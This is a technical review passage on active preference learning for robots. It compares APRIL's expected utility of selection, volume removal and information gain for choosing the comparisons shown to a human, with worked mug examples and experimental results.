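The maze experiment tested both spaces in simulation. The robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so it could not tell apart places far from a wall, and its network had 121 parameters. A program played the expert and preferred whichever trajectory came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Averaged over 41 runs, the robot reached the goal after showing 39 policies, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate, with no learned reward to filter out the poor ones. Learning the reward on the 121 parameters did not give this speed-up. In a second task, in which two robots had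 to explore an arena while staying close together, the learned reward cut the number of judgements by a factor of about ten.

The fitted reward gives zero weight to any cluster that no shown trajectory has visited, so it gives the robot no reason to look for new clusters. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for policies that visited different clusters from those already shown, and adjusted its size according to how often new policies were improvements. How much novelty helps depends on the task. On a 4-by-4 grid, a method that sought only novelty found the best policy after about 20 judgements, while preference-based policy learning needed about 30. In the maze, the novelty-only method did worse than having the expert judge everything. A novelty bonus also treats all unfamiliar behaviour alike, whether or not the expert could plausibly want it.

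### The expected utility of selection

APRIL replaces the sum of reward and novelty with the expected utility of selection (EUS), a criterion from research on product recommendation. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) studies choice queries, in which a system shows a user several products and asks which they like best. The value of a set of products to the user is the value of the one they would pick. The system doesn't know the user's preferences, so it calculates EUS by averaging that value over all the preferences the user might have.

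In APRIL, the set always contains two trajectories, a new one ξ and the incumbent ξ*, which is the best that the expert has seen so far. If the expert always picks the better one, then

EUS(ξ) = E[max(w·φ(ξ), w·φ(ξ*))]

where the average runs over all the weights w that agree with the expert's answers so far. These weights fall into two groups. In W⁺ are those under which the new trajectory is better, and in W⁻ those under which the incumbent is at least as good. This gives an equivalent formula:

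EUS(ξ) = P(W⁺) · E[w·φ(ξ) | W⁺] + P(W⁻) · E[w·φ(ξ*) | W⁻]

Akrour and colleagues don't write out the two probabilities in their version of the formula, although they estimate them later. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) includes them in its general definition.

The mug example shows which plans get a high EUS. Suppose plan c, with features (2, 2), is the incumbent, and the robot has found a new plan d, with features (3, 3). The owner answers without mistakes and, as before, is equally likely to be careful or hurried.

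| New plan shown with c | Careful owner gets | Hurried owner gets | EUS | Expected reward of the robot's best plan after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| b: (0, 4) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| d: (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three plans tie at 3, for different reasons. Showing plan a reveals which owner the robot has, because only the careful one prefers it to c. Both owners prefer d to c, so the answer to that question teaches the robot nothing. Plan d earns its score by being good for everyone. (Without the probabilities, a would score 4 + 2 = 6 and d would still score 3, and the robot would wrongly see a large difference.)

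EUS therefore rewards good behaviour as well as information, whereas information gain, the subject of the next section, would give d a score of zero. Rewarding good behaviour is reasonable in APRIL because Akrour and colleagues wanted a competent policy and treated an accurate reward function as a means to it. An expert who can stop at any time also benefits if the robot keeps showing good behaviour.

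The last column of the table includes something EUS leaves out, which is the robot's chance to switch to a better plan after the answer. A careful owner who picks a gets a plan worth 4. A hurried owner picks c, which is worth only 2, but the robot learns from that answer to switch to b, which is worth 4. Viappiani and Boutilier use the term "expected posterior utility" for the average value of the best choice available after the answer. It is 4 for plan a and 3 for d, so a robot trying only to improve its next decision would ask about a.

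#### When a good recommendation is also a good question

Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the robot can show good options and ask a good question at the same time, if it can choose the whole set and people answer without mistakes. The set with the highest EUS then also has the highest expected posterior utility.

Their proof takes any question and replaces each possible answer with the option that is best given that answer. If the question is {a, c}, the answer "a" points to a careful owner, for whom a is best, and the answer "c" points to a hurried one, for whom b is best. The new set is therefore {a, b}, and its EUS is 4, which equals the expected posterior utility of the original question. The new set's value as a recommendation is always at least as high as the old set's value as a question, so no question can be worth more than the best recommendation.

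The best set of options may not contain the options that are best individually. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with four laptops and two kinds of customer, where one kind cares only about processor speed and the other only about battery life. The two middling laptops have the highest expected value individually, but as a pair their EUS is 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the pair with the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life.

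The tie between a and d arises because APRIL always keeps the incumbent as one of the two options. The expert then only has to watch one new trajectory per question, and the robot only has to search for one policy. But the theorem no longer applies, because the best pair may not include the incumbent. In the mug example, the best pair is {a, b} and the incumbent is c. A weaker guarantee covers a similar procedure, which first takes the option with the highest expected value and then adds the best partner for it. The resulting pair has at least 75% of the value of the best possible pair. In the mug example, this procedure would start with d and add a or b, for an EUS of 3.5 out of a possible 4. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to APRIL, because the incumbent is usually a good option but not necessarily the best one available.

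EUS is also much cheaper to compute. To find the expected posterior utility of a question, the system has to work out the best option after every possible answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, give computing times for a catalogue of 506 products. An exact search took two weeks with expected posterior utility and two days with EUS. A shortcut that repeatedly applies the replacement step from the proof took 0.05 seconds, though it can stop at a set that isn't the best. A robot would save even more, because finding the best option after each answer means solving a new reinforcement learning problem. (The same equivalence holds for a version based on worst-case regret, which uses no probabilities.)

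### How APRIL approximates it

A robot with hundreds of features can't average over every possible w exactly. APRIL makes the calculation manageable in steps, and the first is exact. Reward is linear in w, so the average reward of a trajectory over W⁺ is just its reward under the average weights in W⁺:

E[w·φ(ξ) | W⁺] = E[w | W⁺] · φ(ξ)

The robot therefore needs only the centre of W⁺, the centre of W⁻, and the probability of each. APRIL estimates these with the ranking SVM from preference-based policy learning.

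To approximate the centre of W⁺, the robot assumes that the expert prefers the new trajectory, adds that ranking to the real ones and solves the SVM problem to get w⁺. It then repeats the process assuming that the expert prefers the incumbent, which gives w⁻. This works because the widest-margin solution is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region of consistent weights. That point lies near the region's average when the region is compact, but may not when it is long and thin.

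For the probabilities, APRIL uses 1/F, where F is the minimum that the SVM reached. If the pretended answer agrees easily with the earlier ones, the margin is wide and F is small. If it conflicts with them, F is large. The result is the approximate expected utility of selection:

AEUS(π) = E[ w⁺·φ(ξ) / F(w⁺) + w⁻·φ(ξ*) / F(w⁻) ]

Here π is the candidate policy, and the average is over the trajectories it produces, because noise in the sensors and motors makes each run slightly different.

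Suppose the mug owner has already preferred c to b, and the robot is considering a. The difference in features between c and b is (2, −2), which is also the difference between a and c. Anyone with a linear reward who prefers c to b must therefore prefer a to c. With C = 100, the value APRIL used in its experiments, the SVM gives:

| Pretended answer | Solution | F | 1/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is better than c | w⁺ = (0.25, −0.25) | 0.0625 | 16 |
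| c is better than a | w⁻ = (0, 0) | 200 | 0.005 |

The second answer would contradict the first, so it adds a slack penalty to the SVM's objective and gets a weight close to zero. AEUS is 16 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 16.

The example also shows that the approximation is rough, since the values of 1/F are not probabilities and don't add up to 1. When there are no earlier answers, both values equal twice the squared distance between the two trajectories' features, so a candidate that differs more from the incumbent gets larger weights on both terms. AEUS can rank candidates, but its value isn't an amount of reward.

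APRIL's selection score solves the problem that made the novelty bonus necessary. w⁺ is fitted as if the expert preferred the new trajectory, so if that trajectory visits an unfamiliar cluster, the cluster gets some positive weight. This raises the trajectory's score.

### What the tests showed

Akrour and colleagues first tested AEUS on an artificial ranking problem with no robot. In each of 101 runs, they drew a hidden weight vector and 1,000 items at random, in a space of 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. AEUS repeatedly picked an item to compare with the best one so far. They tested AEUS against a direct estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, random choice, and a simple rule that picked items with one very large feature.

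AEUS came close to the direct estimate. As the number of dimensions grew, the approximation got gradually worse and random choice caught up, because the centre of the largest ball became a poorer substitute for the average. The direct estimate, which served as the benchmark, also got worse because its 10,000 samples covered the space less well. The simple rule did surprisingly well in the first few comparisons, especially in low dimensions. In the 2011 robot experiments, the number of clusters was only known to stay below 1,000, so a real behaviour space could be much larger than any in this test.

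They then tested the full APRIL algorithm on two standard simulated problems. In one, a policy sets the dose of a cancer drug over 12 months, where a higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. In the other, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with a demonstration by the expert, and with CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary search method. Each result is an average of 101 runs.

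| | Cancer treatment | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 397 | 37 |
| The simulated expert prefers | a lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end | reaching the top sooner, or else getting closer to it |
| Inverse reinforcement learning finds the best policy | in the second iteration | after about 7 iterations |
| APRIL catches up | after about 15 comparisons | after about 15 comparisons |
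| CMA-ES | does not catch up | does not catch up |

With 15 comparisons, which carry at most 15 bits of information, APRIL matched a method that had received a full demonstration. That is a strong result for an expert who can't demonstrate. The mountain car was harder for inverse reinforcement learning because each run ended at the top of the hill, so the top never appeared among the features and the learner had to infer the goal from the time spent everywhere else.

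These two experiments don't show how much of the result is due to AEUS. Neither compared AEUS with the older novelty bonus or with choosing policies at random, so only the artificial ranking problem tests the criterion itself. AEUS also lacks the guarantees that Viappiani and Boutilier proved for EUS. Akrour and colleagues left APRIL's convergence and its robustness to wrong answers for later work.

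In both cases, the expert was a short program that never made a mistake and could always distinguish a bad attempt from a slightly worse one. If two policies both left the car in the valley, the program could still identify which had climbed 1 cm higher. A person watching up to 1,000 time steps of each could easily miss that difference.

### Experts who make mistakes

In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag moved to a real robot and found that they could no longer ignore the expert's mistakes, even though they were the experts themselves. They also often saw a new trajectory that was neither better nor worse than the current best, because both were useless, so they added a third answer, "neither". The robot records this answer as two opposite rankings, which shifts its belief towards weights that give the two trajectories about the same reward.

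In a companion paper, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, set out the model of mistakes in more detail. Let z be the new trajectory's true lead in reward over the incumbent, which is negative if it is worse. The expert has a threshold δ. If the two differ by more than δ, the expert always answers correctly, and if they differ by less, the probability of preferring the new one is

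½ + z / (2δ)

The robot doesn't know δ. It assumes that δ can take any value between 0 and some maximum M with equal probability, and that it can change from one answer to the next. Averaging over δ gives

P(new one preferred) = ½ + (z / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / |z|))

for leads of up to M in either direction. A lead of M/10 makes the correct answer 66.5% likely, a lead of M/2 makes it 92.3% likely, and a lead of M makes it certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, there is always some chance of a mistake. Letting δ vary means that the robot doesn't have to conclude from one bad mistake that the expert is unreliable throughout. But M has to be large enough, because a single wrong answer about a pair that differs by more than M would rule out the true weights for good.

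With this model, the robot can keep a probability distribution over w. In the experiment with the real robot, it drew 50,000 weight vectors at random and updated the probability of each after every answer. It could then estimate EUS directly, so it no longer needed w⁺, w⁻ or 1/F.

Mistakes also lower EUS itself, because the expert sometimes picks the worse option, but the loss is small. Errors are common only when the options are close in value, and then picking the worse one loses little. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, Viappiani and Boutilier showed that the expected loss for a pair is never more than 0.279. It reaches that value when the options differ by 1.279 and the person errs about 22% of the time. For plans a and b, which differ by 4 for either owner, the loss is about 0.07. Akrour and colleagues derived a similar limit of about M/19.6 for their model. The robot can therefore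 choose its next trajectory as if the expert made no mistakes, and allow for them only when it updates its belief.

Finding the policy with the highest EUS is still hard, because the larger of two rewards is not a linear function of the features and ordinary reinforcement learning methods can't maximise it directly. The robot gets around this with a series of easier problems:

1. It draws one weight vector from its belief and finds the best policy for it.
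2. It keeps only the weight vectors under which that policy beats the incumbent, and averages them.
3. It finds the best policy for the average, and repeats the last two steps until EUS stops rising.

EUS never falls from one round to the next, but the process can end at a policy that is only locally optimal. The robot therefore repeats the process from many different draws, 50 in the e-puck experiment, and keeps the best result.

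#### A robot that docks

The e-puck is a small wheeled robot with a camera. Its task was to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. Akrour and colleagues reduced the camera image to 16 states, such as "target close and to the left" or "no target in sight", and gave the e-puck five actions. It performed each policy for 80 time steps. The expert then triggered its front sensors to say "better" or its back sensors to say "worse", and put it back at the start.

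After five answers in each of the five runs, the robot had a policy that reached the target. In one run, the expert answered the third question wrongly. The weight on "no target in sight" then rose above all the others and misled the robot, but the robot recovered after the next answer. The task was easy because the robot could reach the target from the start without losing sight of it. The robot also already had a model of how its actions changed the state.

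A simulated grid with 25 states proved harder. The simulated expert preferred whichever trajectory reached the target first, and after 60 answers the robot had learned to reach it in only 75% of the runs. In later rounds, the robot explored too much. Akrour and colleagues tentatively blamed the expert's preferences, which gave no credit for staying at the target. They also suspected that the robot's sample of weight vectors was too small. They advised that an expert must be able to tell good behaviour from very good, and bad from very bad. Otherwise, all behaviour that falls short of the target looks equally wrong, and the robot gets no guidance on how to improve.

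#### Programming by Feedback

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, presented the approach as a way of programming in which the user only ever says which of two results is better. They tested it on more tasks, mostly with simulated users, and counted the answers needed:

| Task | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 |
| Keeping a bicycle upright | 15 |
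| Reaching a target in the 25-state grid | 30 |
| Nao, a humanoid robot, reaching a target pose, 13 states | 10 |
| Nao, 20 states | 24 |

An earlier active method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, which learned about policy parameters instead of behaviour, needed about 15 answers for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. The comparison with APRIL is loose because Wilson and colleagues showed users short clips, while Akrour and colleagues showed them long trajectories.

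The two answers needed for the pole measure only the user's effort. The robot also used 33,000 recorded transitions to learn how the cart moves. Its behaviour space had just nine features, each centred on a different combination of the pole's angle and speed. One of them lay near the balanced position, so the user's answers only had to single out that feature. The grid, whose features did not encode which squares were next to each other, took 15 times as many answers.

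In the grid experiment, Akrour and colleagues varied both how error-prone the simulated user was and how error-prone the robot assumed the user to be. The user's actual reliability had the largest effect on how fast the robot learned. Most surprisingly, the user made more mistakes when the robot underestimated the user's reliability, even though nothing about the user had changed. A robot that makes this error learns less from each answer, so it keeps showing poor trajectories that are hard to tell apart, and the user gets more of them wrong. If it correctly assumes that the user is reliable, it soon shows trajectories with clearer differences. This effect makes the first few questions especially important, because early trajectories are usually all bad.

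The simulated user followed the same noise formula the robot used, so the size of the effect may differ with people. The Nao results are averages of only five runs.

In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk reviewing the field, Akrour (2024) pointed out that methods based on deep neural networks needed more than 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than the earlier methods that generated their own questions. Akrour added that most studies of either kind had relied on simulated users. The two approaches are hard to combine partly because a robot using EUS has to solve a reinforcement learning problem between questions. This takes little time for a small grid or a 16-state robot, but with deep networks each problem could take hours or days on 2024 hardware, far longer than an expert would wait.

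## Picking the comparison that most reduces uncertainty

APRIL treats an accurate reward function as a means to good behaviour. For a robot that will work in many situations, the reward function may be more useful than any single policy, because the best way to carry a mug changes with the room while the owner's weights stay the same. Such a robot can score a question purely by how much it expects to learn about w from the answer. The two main criteria are volume removal and information gain. These would rank all two-option questions identically if people never made mistakes, but human error can make them rank the same questions in opposite orders.

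### Volume removal

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal to learn how people want a car to drive. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's doctoral dissertation (2017), explains the method in detail. At first, the robot considers all weight vectors of length 1 or less equally likely, so its belief is spread evenly over a ball. A question about trajectories ξ_A and ξ_B depends only on the difference between their features, d = φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B). The plane w·d = 0 cuts the ball in two, with the weights that favour ξ_A on one side and those that favour ξ_B on the other. An answer lowers the belief on the side it contradicts, but not to zero, because the person may have made a mistake.

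"Volume" here means the total belief before normalisation, the step in Bayes' rule that makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The volume removed is how much the total shrinks if the robot skips that step. Say the mug owner answers "a" to the question {a, b}. The belief in a careful owner goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.982 = 0.491, the belief in a hurried owner goes from 0.5 to 0.009, and the total goes from 1 to 0.5. The answer removes half the volume, nearly all of it from the belief in a hurried owner.

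The robot can't know the answer beforehand, so it maximises the smaller of the two possible removals:

max_Q min{ E_w[1 − P(ξ_A | Q, w)], E_w[1 − P(ξ_B | Q, w)] }

Each expectation is the overall probability of the other answer. If the robot thinks the person will pick ξ_A with probability p, that answer removes 1 − p of the volume and the opposite answer removes p. The robot therefore asks the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict. Sadigh shows that maximising the expected volume removed, 2p(1 − p), leads to the same choice. The scores below are these expected volumes, which can't exceed 0.5 for two options.

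The robot estimates these averages from sampled weight vectors, which it draws with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability and works without normalisation. The belief also stays log-concave after every answer, which means that it has a single peak and efficient sampling methods exist for it. To speed up the sampling, Sadigh replaces the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer "ξ_A" with a simpler function:

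f(w) = min(1, exp(w·d))

This update leaves the belief unchanged for weights that agree with the answer and lowers it more for weights that disagree more strongly. The belief's peak always includes w = 0, which gives the sampling walk a good starting point. The score estimated from the samples is differentiable, so the robot can construct its trajectories by optimisation instead of picking them from a list.

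Sadigh also proves a bound on how much the robot loses by being greedy, that is, by planning only one question ahead. If the robot may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For example, thirty greedy questions remove at least 95% of what the best strategy could remove with ten. With equal numbers of questions, the guaranteed share is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, a figure that *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) gives for a related method. The proof relies on adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a question can only fall as answers come in. Golovin and Krause had shown in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) that greedy selection works well for any objective that is adaptively submodular and that another question is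 never expected to reduce. The bound doesn't account for errors from sampling or from failing to find the best question. Sadigh adds that if the possible trajectories are too limited, even the best question may remove very little.

#### The driving tests

In the simulations, the robot learned weights for five features of driving: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and avoiding another car. An ideal simulated user compared trajectories using true weights hidden from the robot. Sadigh measured progress by the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the robot's sampled weights, averaged over the sample. The average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the robot has learned the weights perfectly.

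Volume removal learned significantly faster than a baseline that didn't optimise its questions. The baseline picked a traffic situation at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief and showed the best trajectory for each. This was a reasonable comparison because both trajectories were sensible driving under some plausible reward, whereas random steering would have been easy to beat. Volume removal also did better when the robot constructed its questions than when it chose them from a sampled set. The simulated user was ideal, so these results provide little evidence about how the method copes with mistakes.

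Sadigh and colleagues then tested the method with people, who each answered ten questions. The robot began with a reference belief about driving and used each person's answers to personalise it. Participants rated three trajectories on a seven-point scale: the best one for their learned weights, one for slightly altered weights and one for heavily altered weights. They tended to prefer the first. However, most participants ended up with very similar weights, so Sadigh and colleagues do not claim that the method captured individual tastes. They attribute the similarity to the limited features and simulator. The shared starting belief may also have contributed, since ten answers can change it only by a limited amount.

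### Why identical trajectories get a perfect score

In 2019, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a robot can maximise volume removal by showing the same trajectory twice. Suppose a question has K options, and let p₁, …, p_K be the overall probabilities of the answers, averaged over the robot's belief. Then

expected volume removed = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then 1/K. No question can therefore score more than 1 − 1/K. If all K trajectories are identical, the person picks each with probability 1/K whatever their weights are, and the question reaches the maximum. (The published proof averages the squares instead of squaring the averages, which doesn't match the paper's own sampled formula, but the bound holds either way.)

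In the mug example, either answer to a question about {c, c} halves the belief in both owners, from 0.5 to 0.25. The total drops to 0.5, as it did for {a, b}, but normalising puts both beliefs back at 0.5. After ten such questions, 99.9% of the volume would be gone and the robot would have learned nothing. Sadigh's bound is still correct, but it guarantees only that volume is removed.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, had already identified the underlying problem. They model noise by splitting each hypothesis into copies, one for each pattern of mistakes the person might make, so every answer rules out some copies for certain. In these terms, volume removal tries to eliminate as many copies as possible, whichever hypothesis they belong to. A question about two identical trajectories eliminates half the copies of both the careful-owner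 and hurried-owner hypotheses. The person's answer is random, so it doesn't help the robot tell which hypothesis is right.

They also tested this with simulated people who followed the Bradley–Terry formula to choose between lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars. The aim was to identify which of four economic theories best described a person's choices. Picking the question with the least predictable answer, which for two options ranks questions the same way as volume removal, did significantly worse than picking questions at random. Information gain did better than random.

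Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in the driving tests because the optimiser usually gets stuck at a local optimum before it finds a pair of identical trajectories, and a local optimum can be a useful question. Sadigh's simplified function may also have helped. For identical trajectories, d = 0 and f(w) = 1 for every w, so the answer removes no volume. If the robot scored its questions with this function, {a, b} would get 0.491, {a, c} 0.432 and {c, c} 0, which is a sensible order. The proof applies to robots that score questions with the Bradley–Terry model.

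Trajectories that are merely similar also cause problems. Volume removal would choose the earlier question about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 mph because it splits the range in half, no matter how hard it is for the passenger to answer.

### Information gain

The alternative that Bıyık and colleagues propose, information gain, measures how much the robot expects to learn about w. It uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

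H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the robot's current belief minus the entropy it expects to have after the answer:

IG(Q) = H(w) − E_q[H(w | Q, q)]

This is awkward to compute directly, because w may have many dimensions and the robot would have to update its whole belief for every possible answer to every candidate question. Bayes' rule provides a way round this. It implies that P(w | Q, q) / P(w) = P(q | Q, w) / P(q | Q), so

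IG(Q) = E[log₂ P(w | Q, q) − log₂ P(w)]
= E[log₂ P(q | Q, w) − log₂ P(q | Q)]
= H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | Q, w)]

The last line contains only entropies of the answer, which for a comparison has just two possible values. H(q | Q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. E_w[H(q | Q, w)] is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights they might have. The robot therefore looks for a question whose answer it can't predict but the person can give confidently. With M sampled weight vectors, the formula becomes

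IG(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | Q, w) log₂[ M · P(q | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(q | Q, w′) ]

and takes about as much computation as volume removal.

In the mug example, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit for {a, b}, {a, c} and {c, c}, because each answer has an overall probability of 0.5. The person's uncertainty varies between the three questions. For {a, b}, either owner picks their favourite with probability 0.982, which has an entropy of 0.130 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.130 = 0.870 bits. For {a, c}, the probability is 0.881 and the entropy is 0.527 bits, so the gain is 0.473 bits. For {c, c}, the person chooses at random, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 0.

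The next table compares the two criteria before any question and after the owner answers "a" to {a, b}, when the belief that the owner is careful is 0.982. It includes plan d from the previous section, with features (3, 3), which both owners prefer to c.

| Question | Volume removal at the start | Volume removal after "a" | Information gain at the start | Information gain after "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
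| {a, b} | 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.870 bits | 0.090 bits |
| {a, c} | 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.473 bits | 0.038 bits |
| {c, c} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| {d, c} | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, volume removal scores {a, b} and {c, c} equally. After one answer, it prefers {c, c} by a wide margin and even ranks {d, c}, whose answer reveals nothing about the owner, above both useful questions. Once the robot has a good idea of who it is working for, it can usually predict the answer to a useful question, so volume removal gives that question a lower score. The answer to {c, c} is a coin toss, so it never becomes predictable. A robot that uses volume removal is therefore more likely to ask useless questions as it learns more.

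The mistakes cause this difference. If people always picked the better option, their own uncertainty would be zero, and information gain would equal the robot's uncertainty about the answer. For two options, that gives the same ranking as volume removal. (Identical trajectories would still be a problem for either criterion, because neither option is better.)

### Letting people answer "about equal"

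Another way to deal with hard questions is to let people say that they can't choose. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer, based on an older model of consumer choice. It has a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person reliably notices:

P(q = ξ_A | Q, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ_B) − R(ξ_A)))

P(q = "about equal" | Q, w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(q = ξ_A | Q, w) · P(q = ξ_B | Q, w)

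The formula for ξ_B is the same with the two trajectories swapped. When δ = 0, "about equal" has zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The simulations used δ = 1, so someone comparing two equally good trajectories would answer "about equal" 46% of the time and pick each trajectory 27% of the time. A careful owner comparing plans a and b would pick a 95.3% of the time, "about equal" 4.1% and b 0.7%. Under Bradley–Terry, the same owner would wrongly pick b 1.8% of the time.

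With three possible answers, identical trajectories no longer maximise volume removal, because "about equal" is more likely than the other two. This only partly fixes the criterion. At the start of the mug example, {a, b}, the most useful question, would score only 0.538 on volume removal, below {a, c} at 0.648 and {c, c} at 0.642. Information gain would still rank {a, b} first at 0.902 bits, followed by {a, c} at 0.521 and {c, c} at 0.

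People probably differ in how small a difference they notice. In another simulation, Bıyık and colleagues gave each user a random δ between 0 and 2 without telling the robot. Using information gain, the robot still learned faster with the extra answer than without it, though knowing δ helped.

### Tests of the two criteria

The 2019 paper compared the criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, the driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, the robot chose from 500,000 pairs of randomly generated trajectories. One hundred simulated users with random weights answered according to the models above. The robot learned the weights faster with information gain on all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Users also gave fewer wrong answers, and the table shows the average number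 per user.

| Task | Information gain: wrong | Volume removal: wrong | Information gain with extra option: wrong / "about equal" | Volume removal with extra option: wrong / "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 / 6.3 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 11.0 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Fetch arm | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 / 9.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |

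The extra option at least halved the number of wrong answers in every case. Information gain reduced mistakes most in the early questions, when the robot has learned least. But its questions led to only slightly fewer mistakes than randomly chosen ones. So information gain avoids the unusually hard questions that volume removal picks, rather than finding unusually easy ones, while still choosing informative questions.

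These simulated users behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, which favours a criterion that uses the model to predict how confident a person will be. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

They therefore also ran studies with real people, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions without an "about equal" option, 15 from each criterion in random order, and didn't know which criterion produced each question. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

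People found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and the difference between the criteria was significant for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and on average they preferred the one for the reward learned with information gain (p < 0.05). The Fetch study did not include this comparison because computing the trajectories would have taken too long.

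The result on final trajectories matters most, because a robot could ask easy questions without learning anything from the answers. The samples were small, but the results agree with the simulations and the theory. Participants never answered randomly chosen questions, so the studies show that information gain beats volume removal with real people, but not how much better either is than choosing at random.

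### What the guarantees cover

Bıyık and colleagues prove a guarantee for information gain much like Sadigh's. If the robot picks from a finite set of questions, it gathers at least 1 − ε times as much information as the best sequence would, provided it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Their proof relies on the information from a set of questions being submodular, meaning that adding a question to a set never provides more information than adding it to one of that set's subsets. Golovin and Krause state that this requires the answers to be independent of one another once the unknown quantity is fixed, a condition the Bradley–Terry model satisfies.

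However, the information from a set of questions is an average over all the answers people might give, so the proof applies to a robot that chooses all its questions before it hears any answers. The robots in this section choose each question based on the answers so far. For them, the argument needs a stronger property called adaptive submodularity, which requires that the expected benefit of a question not rise after any particular answer. Golovin and Krause prove that eliminating hypotheses has this property when answers contain no mistakes.

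When the owner can make mistakes, information gain doesn't have this property, as the mug example shows. Suppose the robot is 98.2% sure that the owner is careful. The question {a, c} is then worth 0.038 bits. The robot asks about {a, b} instead, and the owner answers "b", which had a probability of only 3.5%. The robot's confidence falls to 50%, and {a, c} is now worth 0.473 bits, about twelve times as much as before. Averaged over both possible answers to {a, b}, though, the value of {a, c} falls from 0.038 to about 0.017 bits, so the weaker property still holds.

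The guarantee for information gain therefore doesn't apply to a robot that adapts. The proof of the paper's rule for when to stop asking relies on the same step. Greedy information gain may still work well in practice, as it did in the tests.

Even where the theorem applies, it compares the robot only with the best fixed list of questions, which can be a weak standard. Golovin and Krause give an example that amounts to finding a cut-off on a scale. With 1,000 possible questions along the scale, a fixed list of 250 has at most an even chance of finding the cut-off. An adaptive learner needs about ten questions because it can halve the remaining range with each answer.

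Golovin, Krause and Ray describe a guarantee for robots that choose each question based on earlier answers. If people make no mistakes and the robot must identify one of n equally likely hypotheses, greedy information gain needs on average at most ln(n) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy. For 1,024 reward functions, this loose bound allows about eight times as many.

They also show that greedy information gain can fail badly when the robot only needs to know which group the true hypothesis belongs to. In some problems with n hypotheses, it needs about n/log n times as many questions as the best strategy, because questions can be worth much more together than separately. Suppose a robot only needs to know whether its owner's weights on two features have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally likely. The robot has to learn both signs, because after learning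 just one, the chance that they match is still 50%. A greedy robot would therefore give both questions a score of zero and might never ask either.

To fix this, Golovin and colleagues propose picking the question expected to separate the most pairs of hypotheses from different groups, with each pair weighted by its probability. This criterion is adaptively submodular, and its guarantee covers mistaken answers. In the lottery simulation, a faster approximation of the criterion beat information gain when the parameters of the economic theories were fixed, but information gain did slightly better when they were uncertain. For the mug, the approximation ranks {a, b}, {a, c} and {c, c} in the same order as information gain.

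### Which criterion recent papers use

Several preference learning papers from 2025 and 2026 use information gain but change other parts of the method. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues change the model of how a person answers. Their robot sets the person's reliability separately for each question, based on which features it predicts the person will attend to. Information gain then automatically favours trajectories that differ in the features that the demonstrations left unclear. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) develops a way to sample neural-network reward models, so that a robot can compute information gain without a linear reward.

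*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) uses information gain to measure question quality. It presents a method called CRED and tests it with ten simulated users on a grid world and on street maps. CRED's questions had higher information gain than the other methods' questions during the first ten rounds, and CRED found the true reward within 15 rounds, sooner than the others. Finding the true reward sooner is the stronger evidence, because a question can have high information gain under a wrong model of the person.

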